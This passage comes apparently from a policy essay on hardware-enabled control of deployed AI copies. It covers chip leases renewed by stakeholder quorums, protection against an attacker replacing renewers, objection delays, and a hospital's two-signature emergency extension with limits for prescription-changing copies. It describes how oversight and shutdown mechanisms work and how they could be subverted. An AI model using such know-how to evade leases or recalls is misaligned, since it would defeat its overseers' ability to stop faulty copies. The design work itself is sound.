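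The rules for changing renewers need the same protection, or an attacker could replace three renewers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that a quorum of preselected stakeholders approve any change to a chip's rules. Delaying each change by one full lease period would also give operators time to object.

As a last protection against coercion, the hospital could hold a single 14-day emergency extension, which two of its senior staff would have to sign. Combined with a six-day lease, the extension would keep a copy running for 20 days without any renewers. It would also let a faulty copy run longer, but only if the staff chose to use it, and they could first phone the developer or another hospital to ask about a recall. The hospital should not have an extension for any copy that can change prescriptions.
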